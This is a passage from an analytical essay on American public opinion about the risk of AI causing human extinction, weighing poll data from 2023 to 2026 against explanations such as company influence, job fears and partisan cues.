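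Using AI does not seem to make people consistently more or less afraid. In an early YouGov poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In Chapman University's 2026 survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. The two surveys asked different questions and probably reached different kinds of users, since early heavy users were likely to be reading about the tools too. The late 2024 poll in MarketingProfs gives this explanation some support, since 49 per cent of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 per cent overall.

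Campaign groups have tried to measure their own influence more directly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, showed people news articles and videos about extinction from AI. It asked them before and after which events might cause human extinction, and more of them named AI the second time. The open question was a good choice because people had to think of AI themselves. But participants answered just after seeing the material, and the organisation was judging its own kind of work, as Soares was at Harvard. The results are a reason to believe that the coverage could change minds, but they don't show how many people outside the study saw or remembered it.

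The timing therefore counts against a large effect from the 2023 statement, and it rules out the later campaigns as causes of the 2025 rise. For 2026, the polls can't separate the effects of the book, the letters, the break-ins and the warnings. That would have required asking the same question about extinction in June, August and late September.

### Who produced the concern

Some critics think the AI companies and their allies manufactured the fear. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's main AI research team, argued in 2023 that large companies were promoting the idea that AI could cause extinction to get regulations that would burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of much the same thing in 2025. Others point out that wealthy donors, including the main funder of Open Philanthropy, have paid for much of the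 research and advocacy on these risks.

The critics are right that companies and donors had motives and money. The heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement, and their staff produced much of the news in September 2026. But the polls fit poorly with the accusation that companies and donors manufactured public concern. Concern fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, even though the advocates were already well funded and the companies' leaders had publicly endorsed the warning. In addition, 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may still find a warning more believable when it seems to go against a company's interests, but this distrust makes it unlikely that Americans were simply deferring to executives.

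A second view is that the public needed no help to become concerned. People had been watching films about murderous machines for decades, and in April 2023, before the extinction statement was published, nearly half of Americans were already concerned. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* when the Associated Press asked him about AI, but his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

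Theusch's answer fits a third view, that concern about AI is mostly about jobs and other harms that people can already see. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 65 per cent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 73 per cent saw a high risk of it hacking secure computers. About half as many saw a high risk of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 per cent).

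Worry about jobs nevertheless explains the changes in the longest series poorly. The share of American workers who told YouGov they were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI was 35 per cent in July 2023, March 2024 and June 2025, and 34 per cent in August 2024, while concern about extinction fell and then recovered. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025. Fear for jobs has grown since then, and may have contributed to the rise in concern about extinction by 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

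A general dislike of AI explains the 2025 rise in concern about extinction better than worry about jobs does. Between March and June of that year, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40 to 47 per cent. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points. Concern about extinction rose by almost the same amount, so some people may have been expressing a low opinion of AI more than a belief about human survival.

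Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as separate sources of hostility to AI. This is plausible, because someone can object to a data centre's noise without fearing extinction from AI. National totals can't confirm it, though. A pollster would have to check whether the same people hold both views.

The second view seems the most accurate about the level of concern, because much of that concern was already present at the start and later campaigns had little visible effect on the polls. It is less convincing about September 2026, when well-known insiders gave people a new reason to take seriously a fear they already had.

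### The parties and the White House

In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. In an August 2025 survey that gave people three choices for causes of extinction, 18 per cent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats, though 56 per cent of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change. When a YouGov survey published by March 2026 asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, Democrats were more worried, by 46 to 37 per cent. The questions differ, but the order of the results suggests that this gap began to open before the Hugging Face break-in.

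Polls from September and October 2026 show a gap on every question, though its size varies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows one of the largest gaps.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | AP-NORC |
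| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC and partners |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | Politico, by 2024 vote |

These gaps are much smaller than the gap on the causes of climate change. CBS News found that views did not closely follow party or age, and a study by Clearer Thinking, a group that researches how people think, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

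President Trump has given his supporters a fairly clear cue. He favours rapid development, argues that slowing down would help China, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 19 September he announced that he would create an AI force, and later that month he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to regulate themselves. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence.

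Since 2023, concern has risen among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives, which is roughly what elite cues would produce. Trump may have reassured conservatives who would otherwise have become more worried. He may also have made liberals more suspicious of a technology he promotes, a reaction like the one Merkley and Stecula found among Republicans on climate. But liberals could have reacted more strongly for other reasons. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. That worry is separate from extinction and could have turned Democrats against AI even if Trump had not promoted it.

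Unlike Gore, opponents of rapid development also have a prominent ally on the right. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington with Sanders in September. Many Republicans already disagree with the White House about regulation, since 54 per cent of them told ABC News and its partners that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 80 per cent of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of the issue, but only 49 per cent of the rest did.
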